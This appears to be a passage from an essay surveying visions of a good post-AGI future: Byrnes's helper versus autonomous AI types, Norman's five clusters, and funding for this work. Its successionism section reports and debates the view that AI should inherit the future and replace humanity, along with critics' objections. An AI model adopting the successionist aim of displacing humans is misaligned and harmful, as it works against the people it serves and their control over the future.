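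### What safety researchers were aiming at

Researchers who never wrote about utopia still had some outcome in mind. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, sorted these outcomes into four types in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024) and acknowledged that the types were caricatures.

- **Helper AIs** do what people ask. Byrnes attributes this vision to the companies that build language models and to most safety researchers who work on machine learning.
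- **Autonomous AIs** do what they think best, and people hope that they have good values. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs here, and so does Byrnes's own research.
- **Enhanced human brains** keep people in charge by making them much more intelligent, perhaps through a merger with AI.
- **No transformative AI** is the aim of people who want never to build it, and of others who only want to wait.

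Byrnes thinks people often fool themselves about helper AIs by making two claims that may not both be true of the same system. They say these AIs would be safe because humans will supervise them closely, and an hour later they say the AIs could compete with less restrained ones because AI thinks so much faster than humans do.

A commenter replied that helper AIs might work for the equivalent of months without human contact, with people checking perhaps 1 per cent of what they do. The commenter thought these AIs would still differ from autonomous ones because people could watch them, retrain them and turn off the server. Byrnes distinguishes the two by what the AI is trying to do. By that test, an AI that designs a better solar cell is a helper even if it rents the laboratory and orders the parts itself, while an AI that talks its fundamentalist creators out of their religion is much closer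 to the autonomous kind, even if it can only chat.

Byrnes's map is evidence against neglect, since it shows that researchers knew roughly what they were working towards. But all four visions are about how people and AI would share control, and don't describe what anyone would do with a good outcome. Most are also temporary. Byrnes says the more common hope for helper AIs is that they will help later people choose the next step, and some supporters of enhanced brains or a pause hope for much the same. He calls this passing the buck, and warns that those later people may be only slightly more capable than we are and will have less time.

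This habit of deferring is probably as important as the reasons Laine and Hinder give. It is also easier to defend, because MacAskill and Ord recommend deferring too. Unlike others who defer, they ask what later people will need in order to choose well.

Byrnes complained that few people were doing this sort of thinking professionally. He said it is complicated, gets no feedback from experiments, and is avoided by academics because it sounds like "weird sci-fi stuff". He named the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, as an exception. The university closed it in April 2024.

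### A map of the positive visions

The fullest survey so far is Ben Norman's *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (June 2026). Norman groups the proposals into five clusters and regards them as parts that people could combine. For instance, a long reflection might end by choosing the starting rules for coherent extrapolated volition.

| Cluster | Main idea | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
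| Abundance aligns incentives | Growth makes cooperation pay better than conflict | People care more about what they have than about outranking others, and defence is easier than attack |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities live by their own values and anyone may leave | Somebody can enforce the right to leave, even against far more capable AI |
| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open until they know more | The cost of waiting is worth paying |
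| Cosmic bargains | Humanity keeps part of the universe and AI gets the rest | AI has a reason to offer the deal and to honour it |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection | AI can do this without distorting what they want |

Norman's main criticism is that most visions describe a stable world but leave out the years of transition before it, when AI is improving quickly, the institutions for managing it are unfinished and who will hold power is undecided. He thinks choices in those years will determine which future people get.

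This is true of the philosophical proposals, but Norman deliberately left out most detailed stories about particular futures, where one would expect to find a timeline. The 2022 contest required a timeline, and Plan A, which came out a month after the survey, is mostly about the transition. But both make convenient assumptions about governments, so they avoid some of the hardest parts.

Norman also suggests that people who seem to disagree about visions often disagree about something else. He names three underlying beliefs:

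- **Which danger is worse.** Someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI will accept more concentrated power, while someone who fears permanent tyranny will want power spread widely.
- **Whether attack or defence is easier.** If attack is easier, a world with many independent powers looks unstable, and a single ruler may seem the only safe choice.
- **Whether moral truth exists and a good enough reasoner could find it.** If so, it makes more sense to ask one superintelligence for the answer.

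These are Norman's impressions, which he didn't test by asking people what they believe. The three beliefs fit some disputes well, such as the one between Buterin and Nielsen over whether defence can keep up, but they explain much less of the disagreement about the good life. Yudkowsky and Pearce could agree on all three and still disagree about whether utopia should include heartbreak, unless one persuaded the other that his view was morally true.

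Norman lists several gaps in his survey. Nearly all its visions come from AI safety, analytic philosophy and the online communities around them, and he would like to see some from religious and non-Western thought. Most describe AI systems as tools, threats or infrastructure, and few address the possibility that the systems might matter morally. Many leave unclear whether humans would still make the important decisions, live as protected beneficiaries of something smarter, or disappear.

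### Successionism

Successionists have a definite answer to that last question. They believe AI should inherit the future, and that humanity's role is to produce worthy successors and then hand over to them. Norman left successionism out because people disagree so strongly about whether it is a positive vision.

The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward a version of this view in *Mind Children* (1988). Byrnes names two prominent AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expect AI to become a successor species and are content with that. He thinks they do nothing in particular to steer the change except try to make it happen as soon as possible. Norman also finds the view in some of Robin Hanson's writing.

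Supporters compare the handover to one generation succeeding another. Parents don't own the future, and they can't expect their great-grandchildren to share their values. Someone from 1500 would be appalled by much of modern life, yet few of us think people in 1500 should have prevented it. If AI systems turn out wiser and happier than we are, it may seem petty to insist that the future belong to creatures with human bodies.

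The comparison depends on the successors having lives worth caring about. Bostrom has warned of a future full of marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he likens to a Disneyland with no children. Human children also resemble us in ways an AI might not. Whatever they come to believe, they are born with roughly our capacity for friendship, boredom and pity. Byrnes's research programme is to work out how the brain produces these social instincts and build the better ones into AI, which he could then trust much as he trusts the next generation of humans. He still has mixed feelings about creating such a species, partly because most people don't want it.

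A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected more sharply that someone who called for the extinction of a single ethnic group would not get a serious hearing, yet people who look forward to the replacement of everyone get invited onto podcasts. That is a fair reply to anyone who would let AI kill us or starve us out. It is less fair to someone who imagines people living full lives alongside AI and choosing to have fewer children, although Carlsmith's point about locusts suggests that it might be hard to keep the process that gentle.

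Evidence can settle only part of this. Norman points out that it is a philosophical question whether permanently losing power would be bad for humans if their successors flourished. Two people could agree on every fact about the successors, including how happy they were, and one could still regret the loss of the human world.

### Money and staff

There seem to be no published figures comparing the money or people devoted to describing a good future with those devoted to work on risks. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) comes closest, with a rough guess about neglect that implies $1 to $10 goes to flourishing for every $100 that goes to survival. The flourishing figure includes work to prevent military coups and write laws for space, so the amount spent on describing a good future would be smaller still.

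The organisations that train people for this work are small. According to *AIS Collab is piloting an AGI preparedness course*, the Better Futures Fellowship planned to start its first groups on 31 August 2026. Each would have four to eight people and run part-time for nine weeks. A proposal on the funding site Manifund for another such fellowship mentions a scarcity of well-trained people in "the flourishing futures field". It was a request for money, so it isn't neutral evidence.

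Spending is also a poor measure of neglect here, because alignment researchers need expensive computers to test their methods, while philosophical work like Nozick's needs little more than a library. Money would help more with the practical side of a vision. Properly checking Plan A's supplements, for instance, would take engineers, economists and people who have negotiated treaties.
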